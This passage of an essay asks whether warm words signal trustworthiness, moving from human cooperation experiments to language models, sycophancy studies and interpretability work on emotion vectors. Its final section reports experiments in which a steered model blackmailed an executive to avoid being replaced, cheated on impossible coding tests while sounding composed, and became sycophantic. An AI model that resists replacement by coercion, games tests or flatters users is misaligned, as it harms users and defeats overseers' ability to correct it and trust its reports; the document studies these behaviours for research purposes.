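| Sparks and colleagues, first | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.96 | 59% |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | Yes | 2.19 | 1.30 | 66% |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | Yes | 4.00 | 1.47 | 69% |
| Brosig | 10 minutes, pairs | Yes | 2.58 | 1.36 | 67% |
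| All six announced games | 10 to 30 minutes | Yes | 2.19 | 1.30 | 66% |

On the combined figure, a good impression raises your estimate that the stranger will cooperate from 60% to 66%, just short of the 67.5% you would need to go into the restaurant business with them. Only the result of the third Canadian experiment, with its open choices, would raise the estimate above 67.5%. The true ratios may be lower, because people who trust too readily will also trust more defectors. If players trusted 70% of defectors, the combined figure would give a ratio of 1.2 and an estimate of 64%.

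A bad impression should change your estimate more than a good one. With the same odds ratio, people would distrust 25.5% of cooperators and 42.9% of defectors, so if the stranger struck you as a likely cheat, your estimate should fall from 60% to 47%. You would already have stayed out at 60%, so this wouldn't change your decision. If you had started at 75%, the same impression would lower your estimate to 64%, and you would decide against the restaurant.

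The figures are much worse for the evolution of a conscience. If half the population are cooperators and people pair up by these impressions, as they did by the open manner, about 52% of cooperators get a cooperating partner, compared with 48% of defectors. That gap of about 4 percentage points is far below the 50 that cooperators need in Frank's game. Manson and colleagues doubt that the accuracy they observed, even among the people who watched the films, could have supported the evolution of cooperation between people who meet once.

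Frank's theory could still hold if our ancestors knew each other for much longer before judging each other. People in the 1993 experiment had half an hour to get acquainted, while Frank's restaurant example involves two friends. But friends also have reputations to protect, so it is hard to tell which of the two explanations their good judgement of each other supports.

### Do people who smile more cooperate more?

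Some researchers have looked for the signs that people might be reading. In the 2012 experiment by Reed and colleagues, people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to do so than people who showed contempt. According to Manson and colleagues, this was true of smiles with and without the raised cheeks of a Duchenne smile. *Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation* (Deng, Hosseini and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect as stronger for Duchenne smiles, which could also be true.

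To measure how generous people were before they talked to each other, Deng and colleagues had ninety students in Tokyo play a prisoner's dilemma against what the students believed was an unseen experimenter. Each had 150 yen and could give away any part of it, which the researchers would double. The students then talked in pairs for ten minutes and played the same game with each other. Coders marked every smile in the last five minutes of each conversation, second by second.

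Students who showed more Duchenne smiles gave more to their partners, but smiling explained only about 6% of the variation in giving. Students who had given more in the first game also smiled this way more often, and once the analysis included first-game giving, smiles no longer reliably predicted giving in the second. The total effect of earlier giving on later giving was 0.512, of which 0.022 ran through smiles, and the confidence interval for that part included zero.

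Deng and colleagues conclude that we should reconsider whether the Duchenne smile is an effective signal of cooperative intent. They may be right, but their result is weaker evidence against Frank's theory than it seems. If sympathy causes both the smile and the generosity, then seeing someone smile shouldn't help you predict their generosity once you know how sympathetic they are, just as a thermometer won't help you predict whether a pond will freeze if you already know the temperature. But you don't know how the man on the train behaved in an earlier game, so the useful figure for you is the simple link between smiling and giving, which is small.

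Students whose partners smiled more also did not reliably give more, after accounting for the students' own generosity in the first game. Yet average giving rose from 57% of the money in the first game to 75% in the second. Talking to someone for ten minutes may make people kinder to that person whether or not he smiles, although students also played the second game, unlike the first, with a fellow student. In *Cooperativeness as a Personality Trait and Its Impact on Cooperative Behavior*, Deng, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) counted only Duchenne smiles that came with a direct gaze, and again smiles did not explain the link between generosity before and after the conversation. They reanalyzed conversations from the same 90 students rather than running a new experiment.

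Cooperative people may also have more expressive faces in general, rather than just smiling more. Joanna Schug and colleagues found in 2010 that people who made more generous offers in an ultimatum game showed more emotion of any kind when they received unfair offers. If so, a flash of annoyance at a rude waiter would be as encouraging as a smile, and someone who is always pleasant would be harder to judge.

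### When an angry face adds something

Frank's theory covers threats as well as promises, and one experiment on threats varied the facial expression itself. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker used the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. Before making an offer, each proposer saw a film clip of an angry or neutral face and a written threat in which the responder demanded either half or 70% of the money.

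With $10 to divide, a responder who insists on $5 is easy to believe, since people often refuse offers they consider unfair. A responder who insists on $7 is claiming he would turn down $5 or $6, and a proposer may reasonably doubt that. Proposers offered more to an angry face than to a neutral one when the demand was for 70%, but the expression made no difference when the demand was for half.

This is what we would expect if people treat anger as evidence about what someone will do. If the words are already believable, an angry expression adds little. The same should hold for warmth. A kind expression won't change your mind about a cousin who has repaid every loan, but it could change your mind about a stranger whose promise you have no other reason to believe. The stranger also has the most to gain from faking it.

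The higher offers that Reed, DeScioli and Pinker report show only that proposers believed the anger. The three researchers take this result as support for the idea that angry expressions are honest signals, but for that to be true, responders who looked angry would also have to be more willing to refuse. A bluffer who could produce the same face would have got the same higher offer.

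## Which of these constraints are missing when a language model writes warm text?

Suppose the man on the train is instead a travel app that runs on a language model. You have been writing to it for two hours, and its messages have been sympathetic about your mother's illness and have used her name. It then offers to book you a hotel. The company behind it earns a commission from some hotels but not others, so you want to know whether the app will recommend the hotel that suits you or one that pays the company. You can ask this question about intent whether or not the app feels anything.

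### What a warm sentence costs to produce

A letter of condolence can take a whole evening to write, and according to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), the effort of putting a feeling into words helps to authenticate it. Job applications provide some evidence that effort in writing used to be informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) used click data from an online platform to measure how long workers spent on each application, and a language model to judge how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models, a well-fitted proposal predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Employers therefore had good reason to value well-fitted proposals before a program could write them in seconds.

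A language model does essentially the same calculations whether the next word-piece belongs to "I'm so sorry" or to "request denied". Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, measured the electricity this takes, using 10,000 conversations in which the user's last message was a thank-you. For Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the energy used by the graphics chip, in milliwatt-hours, was approximately

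$$E \approx 0.0605\,s + 2.13\,g + 0.000287\,sg + 0.29$$

where s is the number of word-pieces in the conversation so far and g is the number in the reply. If the conversation is 500 word-pieces long and the reply is 100, the chip uses about 258 milliwatt-hours, enough to light a 5-watt bulb for three minutes. Larger models use more. Nothing in the formula depends on what the words mean, so a warm reply and a cold reply of the same length cost the same.

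A warm reply may be longer than a cold one, and some models write out pages of working before they answer, which takes more electricity. But these extra costs are no higher for an assistant that would send you to the wrong hotel than for one that wouldn't, and they fall on the company that runs the model.

People also have a limited amount of attention to give. *Absence makes the heart grow fonder*, a study of phone calls, found that the longer two people had gone without speaking, the longer their next call lasted. It describes time as a kind of capital that people have to allocate among their relationships. *A Shared Intentionality Account of Uniquely Human Social Bonding* counts it as costly signalling when a friend spends time with you on something she could do alone, such as watching a film, because it shows that she wants to share the experience with you in particular. Anat Perry's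 *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) similarly holds that people value human empathy partly because it is limited and demanding.

A company can run many copies of a model at once, so the two hours the travel assistant spent on your mother took nothing away from anyone else. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes chatbots as having infinite time to listen. In practice the number of chips limits how many people a model can answer, but the company decides how many chips to buy and how much each customer may use the model.

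Your mother's name also means less coming from the app than from the man on the train, who could remember it only because he listened. A chat app usually feeds the whole conversation back into the model before each reply, as Delavande and colleagues did in their experiment. The name in a reply shows only that your earlier message was part of the input, which you could have assumed.

### What the words do not bind

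Warm conduct separates people who care from people who don't when it costs the second group more. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, relate this difference to how much one person values another. Let w be the weight someone puts on your welfare compared with his own, b the benefit to you of his help and c its cost to him. He will help, even if he gets nothing in return, when

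$$w \times b > c$$

If an evening of his help is worth 10 to you and he gives up 4 to provide it, he helps when w is above 0.4. In the paper's model, people also help to earn trust, and under suitable conditions only those who value you enough to return that trust find it worthwhile. The paper's example is the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Skilled women hunters give away a larger share of their catch than less skilled ones do, and those who share generously tend to partner with other generous hunters.

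A hunter who divides her catch has less meat afterwards, but a language model gives up nothing when it writes "I care about how this goes for you". A version of the model disposed to cheat you would produce the same sentence with the same calculations. The differential cost is therefore zero, as it was when an evening of helping cost every colleague 9, and here the cost itself is also close to zero. The company also pays the same for warm words whether its assistant is honest or not.

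Readers can't see a blush in text, whether it comes from a person or a model, so a model lacks this signal compared with someone sitting opposite you but not compared with a pen friend. But a pen friend's feelings may affect his choice of words without his noticing. Developers train a model partly on scores for its replies, so if people prefer sympathetic wording, training makes it more common. Researchers can look inside the network for states, which some call emotion vectors, that might show more than the wording does, but you can't see those in the app.

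An emotion can commit someone only if it lasts until the temptation comes. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love* explains that researchers describe love as a commitment device because people in love pursue a partner, display commitment and signal fidelity. The adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour don't fade like a feeling, and they ordinarily stay the same when a conversation ends. A model could therefore be steadier than a person. But this also means your conversation about your mother leaves no trace in those numbers. Unless the app saves notes and feeds them into later conversations, nothing from today's exchange will affect which hotel the model recommends next week. If some disposition does stop it from recommending the wrong one, it had that disposition before you mentioned your mother.

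A model's disposition can also change within a single conversation. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models for sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery beyond what the evidence supports. In conversations of ten turns, a simulated user insisted, pushed back or steered towards a preferred answer. Across 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, the most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure, which happened in 33% of conversations on average. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a sound and friendly first answer was a poor guide to what the same model would write later in the conversation.

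Finally, your cousin keeps his word partly because he would lose friends and business if he didn't. The travel assistant has no friends or business to lose. If it cheats enough people, the company may lose customers and may retrain or withdraw the model, so the constraint still exists, but it acts on the company.

| Constraint | In people | When a language model writes | Who bears what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
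| Effort per message | Finding the words takes time and thought | Almost absent, and the same for warm and cold replies of equal length | The company running it pays for electricity and chips |
| Attention that others can't have | An hour with you is an hour away from someone else | Absent for practical purposes | The company buys capacity or limits use |
| Differential cost | Helping is a greater burden for someone who doesn't care | Absent | Nobody |
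| Involuntary expression | Blushes and spontaneous laughs are hard to produce at will | Absent from the text | Nobody |
| An emotion that lasts until the temptation | Guilt may still be there when a promise becomes inconvenient | Weakened: dispositions persist, but the warm exchange doesn't affect them | The developer can change the dispositions |
| Punishment and reputation | A cheat loses friends and business | Moved elsewhere | The developer and the company running the app |

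### When nearly every reply is warm

The stranger's warm manner had a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised your estimate that he was trustworthy from 60% to 75%. Let T now mean "the assistant will recommend the hotel that suits you", and start again from 60%. Suppose that developers have trained all such assistants to be friendly, so that 98% of their replies are warm whichever hotel they would recommend. After a warm reply,

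$$P(T \mid W) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.98}{0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.98} = 0.6$$

Your estimate hasn't moved. A longer conversation doesn't help, because each warm reply multiplies the odds by 1.

If trustworthy assistants are warm 98% of the time and untrustworthy ones 97%, a warm reply raises the estimated probability that an assistant is trustworthy from 60% to 60.2%. A cold reply would be stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to 50%, but only about one reply in 42 would be cold.

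These percentages are invented, but Pulipaka and colleagues report similar ones. Besides sycophancy, they measured how often a model ignored, distorted or overrode what users had said about their feelings, circumstances or choices. With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), seven of the eight models each did this in at most 5.5% of the 110 conversations that tested for it. Their sycophancy varied far more. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%.

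Suppose you are writing to either GPT-6 Astra or Gemini, and you think there is a 60% chance that it is Astra, which gives way less often. An acceptable response should raise your estimate only to 61%, because Astra responded acceptably to what users shared in 99.1% of the conversations and Gemini in 94.5%. The eighth model, xAI's Grok 4.6, failed to respond acceptably in 26.4% of conversations, but its sycophancy rate of 26.2% was almost the same as Astra's. These results don't measure intent, because giving way to a user isn't the same as acting against him, but they do show that models can be about equally considerate and behave very differently under pressure.

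### Training a model to sound warmer

The most detailed experiment on making a language model warmer is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*. It defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, so a model can count as warm whether or not that inference is correct.

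The researchers collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself), which means they trained them further, on the rewritten replies. To check whether this had worked, they used GPT-2, a small older model, to compute how much more probable each reply would be after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". This is also a kind of likelihood ratio, but it concerns who usually writes in such a style. Replies became much warmer within two passes through the training data, and human raters also found them warmer.

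Next they asked the original and the warm version of each model the same questions. There were 500 on general knowledge, 500 on popular misconceptions, 500 on medicine and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate in all four:

| Task | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
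|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Popular misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjusting for task and model, the average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, more than any of these averages. In an example from the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a user suggests that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replies that he died in Berlin, while the warm one invites the user to explore an intriguing piece of history and claims that declassified documents support the idea.

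The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When a user sounded sad, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points, and when the user was admiring or deferential, it shrank to 5.2. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference. When a user stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm the mistaken belief. A warm model is therefore especially likely to tell an unhappy, mistaken user that he is right.

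To test whether any further training would have done this damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, so in this experiment warmth would if anything have taken less computation. Length didn't explain the warm models' extra errors, because the gap in error rates was still 7.0 points after adjusting for it.

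Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, and included a version with the original replies unchanged. This neutral training also did harm. Llama's score on a test of popular misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with both neutral and warm replies. Its mathematics score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with neutral replies but rose to 0.41 with warm ones. They conclude that much of the damage comes from training a model on casual conversations and then testing it on something else.

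This is a good objection for small models. It is weaker for the larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues also trained on cold replies, since the cold versions learned from the same conversations and stayed about as accurate as before. But cold replies may also teach a model to be direct, so a neutral control would help for the larger models too. Shi and colleagues also trained their models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. After warm training on these, most scores stayed roughly the same, but honesty under pressure fell in all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama. This second training set had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of that fall came from warmth.

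The two groups disagree about the side effects of warmth training. Both made models warmer by training them on a few thousand rewritten conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues needed only two or three graphics chips for each of the four models they trained themselves. So a developer can add a warm manner to whatever dispositions a model already has. In the travel assistant example, the developer can largely choose how often an untrustworthy assistant sounds warm.

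Neither experiment provides evidence about intent. A model that agrees that Hitler escaped gains nothing from the error, and no test gave a model a reason to favour somebody else over the user, like the commission in the hotel example. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The researchers also didn't take a model disposed to cheat people and make it warm, although nothing in the procedure seems to require a well-disposed model.

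### Are emotional words a cost?

*Appropriateness of Empathy in AI* (Juan, Wang and Lee, 2026) proposes applying signalling theory directly to chatbots, treating empathy as a signal whose credibility depends on the relative cost invested in it. The paper proposes three measures of that cost: emotional richness (the strength and variety of the emotional language), perspective-taking (how far a reply acknowledges or rephrases the user's point of view) and contextual anchoring (the use of details the user has given). On the third measure, "your mom's surgery" counts as a high-cost signal and "that situation" as a low-cost one.

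The proposal then compares the empathy that a user's message calls for (demand) with the empathy in the reply (supply):

$$\text{Appropriateness} = 10 - |\,\text{Demand} - \alpha \cdot \text{Supply}\,|$$

The factor α is below 1 because people rate chatbots as less empathetic than humans even when their wording is similar. Juan and colleagues plan to test the formula on an existing set of annotated conversations but have not yet reported results.

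A person who mentions your mother's surgery has had to make the effort to listen and remember. For a model, the three measures describe only the wording of the reply, not what it took to produce. The paper's high-cost example of emotional richness is "I'm really sorry, that must feel overwhelming", and its low-cost example is "Ok, I understand". The first has about five more word-pieces. On the formula for Llama 3.1-8B, those take roughly 11 milliwatt-hours, which would light the 5-watt bulb for eight seconds. The cost would also have to be higher for an insincere sender, but the extra word-pieces take the same energy whatever the model would do next.

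Juan and colleagues partly accept this. They treat a chatbot's perspective-taking as a "linguistic proxy" that implies no inner understanding, and add checks against superficial mimicry, such as whether the reply responds to the belief or emotion the user expressed. These checks can show that a reply fits the message, but not that a system that didn't care would have had more trouble producing it.

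The word "cost" suits the user's half of the formula better than the chatbot's. Somebody who writes about his mother's surgery spends time on it and reveals something private, so his message can be a costly signal of what he needs. The chatbot's half would be better described as a measure of fit, which could still help a developer whose model is too gushing or too curt. But if demand is 8 and α is 0.8, a chatbot gets the full 10 points only when it supplies 10, more empathy than the message called for. Training a model on this score would teach it to make up for people's doubts with stronger language, and a model that recommends the hotel that pays a commission could earn the score just as easily.

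### Could warm words still tell you something?

A defender of the travel assistant might argue that making its words warmer could also make its conduct kinder. People who write "thinking of you" often also bring soup to a sick friend, and a model trained to predict human writing will have learned which kinds of wording and conduct go together.

Some of this does seem to happen. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that training a model to write warmly would also make it more accommodating, because the two occur together in human writing. They trained models only for a warmer style, and the models also became readier to agree with people who were sad and mistaken. They point to other research in which training a model on insecure code or bad advice led to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

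But in this case, the white lie came along with the warmth. Telling an unhappy friend what he wants to hear may be kind, but it is not the loyalty you would need from a business partner. Human writing also contains plenty of affectionate letters from swindlers. And the connection between warmth and white lies doesn't seem hard to loosen. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a system prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. With it, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini and from 27.4% to 8.2% in Astra, while the models failed to respond acceptably to users' feelings and circumstances in at most 2 of 110 conversations. A prompt that stressed accuracy in a neutral tone reduced Gemini's sycophancy further, to 7.4%, but raised those other failures from 5.5% to 41.8%. The researchers had tuned the first prompt to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

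If developers then train every assistant to be friendly, that also limits what human writing can contribute. If untrustworthy assistants are warm 97% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a warm reply is at most 1/0.97, or about 1.03, even if trustworthy ones are always warm. That would raise a 60% estimate that an assistant is trustworthy to 60.7%.

The developer's reputation is a better reason for trust. If you catch the man on the train in a lie, he loses one loan. An assistant that steered a million people to the wrong hotels would almost certainly be exposed, even if each user independently had only one chance in 100,000 of noticing and making it public. Developers do respond to complaints. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality in 2025 because of concerns about sycophancy.

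Reputation is a reason to start from a higher figure than 60%, but it applies as much to a curt assistant as to a friendly one from the same company, so it doesn't change what the warm words add. Reputation can even reward warmth itself, because users notice a change of tone at once but may never learn that another hotel would have suited them better. Nautilus reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reversed a later change to ChatGPT after users complained that it sounded like a robot. Someone who fine-tunes a friendly assistant to sell fake investments for a month has no reputation to protect.

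A company could still send a costly signal through something other than tone. It could promise in its contract to compensate customers whom its assistant misleads, which would cost it more if the assistant misled many of them. This promise could separate honest companies from dishonest ones, as long as customers could tell when they had been misled and a court would enforce the contract.

Finally, talk can be informative without being a costly signal, as it was when Sally told her employer which job she could do. If you ask the travel assistant which platform your train leaves from, you have good reason to believe the answer, because you and the company both want you to catch the train. A company that relies on subscriptions also has what Barclay and colleagues call a stake in you, since it does better if you find the app useful enough to keep. None of this depends on a warm tone, so the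 answer about the platform would be just as believable without the good wishes for your mother.

The company's interests and yours diverge when you ask about the hotel. The company wants you to trust the assistant whether or not the recommendation is good. Sally was in the same position once the demanding job paid better. With a companion app, interests can diverge more gradually. The company may benefit from your feeling less lonely, but only until you feel well enough to cancel the subscription.

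## Does a language model have inner states that show in its text or govern what it does?

Warm words cost the travel assistant's owner almost nothing and commit the assistant to nothing, but they could still be evidence of how it will treat you. A liar's voice tends to rise slightly in pitch, and although the rise takes no effort, it is informative because lying tends to cause it. If some state inside a language model influenced both its sympathetic wording and its choice of hotel, the wording would be evidence about the choice. If that state also persisted when a commission was on offer, the model would have something like the conscience that, in Frank's theory, keeps people faithful.

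Researchers can record every number a language model computes, change some of them and run the model again, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a man's brain while he asks you for a loan. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) recorded and changed such numbers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

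### Finding an emotion in a list of numbers

A language model passes each word-piece through a series of layers, and each layer produces a new list of thousands of numbers. You can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An emotion vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to an emotion concept, such as "sad" or "proud".

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words. For each one they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all, in which a character had the emotion but the text never named it. In one story about guilt, a man who has pawned his grandmother's ring keeps wiping his palms on his jeans. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over all the stories about each emotion. Call that average u_e for emotion e, and call the average over all emotions ū. The vector for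 e is then

$$v_e = d_e - \sum_k (d_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k, \quad \text{where} \quad d_e = u_e - \bar u$$

Subtracting ū removes what all the stories have in common. The p's are the main directions in which the model's activity varies when it reads dialogues without emotion, so taking them out removes differences unrelated to emotion.

Suppose each list held only two numbers, and sad stories averaged (3, 6) while happy ones averaged (7, 4). Subtracting the overall average, (5, 5), from the sad average gives the sad direction, (−2, 1). If the second number also varies a lot in emotionless text, the researchers discard it, which leaves (−2, 0). A passage then counts as sad if its first number is low.

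The vectors might have picked up only the vocabulary of the stories, so the researchers tested them on other text. One test used messages from someone who had taken Tylenol for pain, and changed only the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, than at 1,000. In another test, the "sad" vector was active in response to a message about a dog's death that didn't mention sadness.

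Also, the direction in which the vectors differed most correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and another direction correlated with ratings of how intense it is (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because even a much simpler program that had learned how words are used might give a similar result.

A vector that lights up at the right moments could be a by-product that does no work in the model. To find out, the researchers used steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector while the model runs to see what changes:

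$$h' = h + s\,N\,\hat v_e$$

Here h is the model's activity at some layer, v̂ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, N is the typical length of h at that layer, and s is the strength of the push. At a strength of 0.05, the push is one twentieth as long as N.

### The "loving" vector

The researchers wrote twelve messages that implied different emotions, from a baby's first steps to an eviction notice, and the "loving" vector was active just before Claude's reply to every one. They also wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone, including one from a user who had put all his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency and one that called Claude's last answer useless. In all eight, the "loving" vector became much more active between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

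Sympathetic wording seems to have a counterpart inside the model that forms before the first word appears. Across the emotion vectors, activity just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with activity during its first 20 word-pieces. But if the "loving" vector rises before nearly every reply, you can learn almost nothing from its rise, as from the wording, about which assistant you are dealing with.

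The vector also affects what Claude does. In tests where users held unlikely beliefs or pressed Claude to back down, adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made it more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters and had become afraid to paint. Claude normally replied that people remember the hits and forget the misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it called his gift profound and encouraged him to paint hopeful scenes. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to write warmly made them more likely to affirm mistakes.

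A borrower who agrees with everything you say is no more likely to repay you. These tests also gave Claude no reason to put anyone else's interests ahead of the user's, so they can't show how more "loving" activity would affect the hotel recommendation.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities and rated the activities on the Elo scale used for chess players. Being trusted with something important got 2,465 points, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings got 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, that would turn an even match into one the activity wins 77% of the time. When the researchers asked what defrauding the elderly was like, Claude normally declined to help with fraud, but with the vector added at a strength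 of 0.3 it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". In this experiment, the vector made whatever Claude was reading about more attractive to it, including fraud.

### Desperation, calm and cheating

The restaurant game tests what someone does when his interests and yours conflict, and two of the experiments set up a similar conflict. In the first, Claude acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it used the affair to blackmail him.

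The second used programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, Claude had to write a function that passed a test by adding up 100,000 numbers in a tenth of a millisecond. Python needs about five times as long. But the numbers in the tests happened to be evenly spaced, so a function could pass by checking a few of them and applying a formula, though it would give wrong totals for other lists.

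| Change to the model (strength 0.05) | Blackmail, one scenario | Cheating, list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. These strengths are the two ends of the scale, so neither figure is the rate for an unaltered model.

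These are large effects on conduct, and the vectors came from short stories that had nothing to do with programming. So a model can have states that influence whether it cheats. Adding a little of the anger vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot made Claude expose the affair to the whole company, which cost it its leverage. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, and Claude then expressed few moral reservations. Nervousness seems to have partly restrained Claude, as guilt restrains people in Frank's account.

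The blackmail figures come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The researchers also steered the model by changing its internal activity, and strong enough steering can degrade its understanding. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an ordinary assistant would do these things. But the researchers also have some evidence from unsteered runs. They ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each, and in the versions that led to more blackmail, the model tended to show more "desperate" activity and less "calm" activity before it had written anything.

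### Does desperation show in the text?

When the researchers subtracted "calm" in the list task, Claude's working was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT", and it included a question about whether Claude was supposed to cheat. This resembled the leakage Ekman and Friesen expected in liars. The outbursts became more common as the researchers subtracted more "calm".

Adding "desperate" had a different effect. In the transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues present, Claude tried the honest method, saw it fail, examined the tests and wrote the cheating version, all in the tone of a competent programmer. Nothing in the wording suggests desperation, so a careful reader could have caught the cheating only by checking the code. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that cheating without visible signs of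 desperation happened in some cases, not all.

How much of a model's inner state shows also depends on which text you can read. In the blackmail scenario, Claude reasoned in a private scratchpad, which became frantic when "desperate" was added. In a run without steering, "desperate" was very active while Claude planned the threat, but the email it drafted to the executive was careful and businesslike. A user of the travel app would normally see only the equivalent of the email.

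### Saying "I'm fine"

A person who is polite while furious has an emotion that his words don't express. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for this case in an appendix on what they call emotion deflection. They had a model write dialogues in which a character had one emotion and displayed another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible combinations of 15 emotions. In their example, Cameron has lost a promotion that he needed to pay medical bills, but he pleasantly tells a colleague that the other candidate will do well. They then computed a vector for each real emotion as before.

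The hidden-anger vector had very little resemblance to the ordinary "angry" one, though the two should have been similar if these vectors stood for hidden feelings. The new vectors were active where a character denied an emotion that the situation implied, as when someone insists that it's just family stuff after a friend asks what is wrong. Without steering, a character whose grandmother had just died said that he felt lost without her. Adding the hidden-sadness vector made him conceal his sadness, and he said he was fine and needed to be alone. Subtracting the ordinary "sad" vector instead made him cheerful, and he said he was really excited.

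When Claude replied calmly to users' insults, and when it drafted the blackmail email, the vector for deflected anger was active while the ordinary anger vector was not. The researchers interpret the deflection vectors as representing the act of not showing an emotion, rather than hidden anger, because adding them changed the rate of blackmail only modestly or not at all, whereas adding a moderate amount of the ordinary anger vector raised it. They can't explain why the deflection vectors are also active when users praise Claude warmly.

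An instrument that detects "I'm fine" is still useful, because a polite email looks the same whether or not the situation called for anger. It would show that the model is writing the kind of text that covers up a feeling, but not that the model has one.

### Would the state last until the temptation?

Frank's theory depends on emotions that are strong, lasting and visible in advance. Steering shows that some of Claude's states can be strong enough, and the example of the composed programmer shows that they aren't always visible. The comparison with people is weakest on how long the states last.

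Someone who has had terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words. In a story, they follow the character's emotions. When Claude was asked to write a monologue for a fictional AI that had started to pursue its own goals, the "guilty" vector was active throughout, although Claude had only done what it was asked.

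The vectors aren't specific to the assistant, either. The researchers computed one set from the assistant's emotions during its own turns and found it almost the same as a set computed from the user's emotions during the user's turns. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names made little difference. The model seems to have one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for whoever is listening. If you asked it to write a swindler's love letter, the "loving" vector would presumably be active, just as it is when the travel assistant asks about your mother, so you couldn't tell the two apart by reading the vector.

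The researchers then looked for a lasting mood. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activity, to recognise what a character felt even when he was hiding it or talking about something else. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% for characters chatting about a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. They conclude that the model either holds any lasting state in a form their methods would miss or recomputes it when needed.

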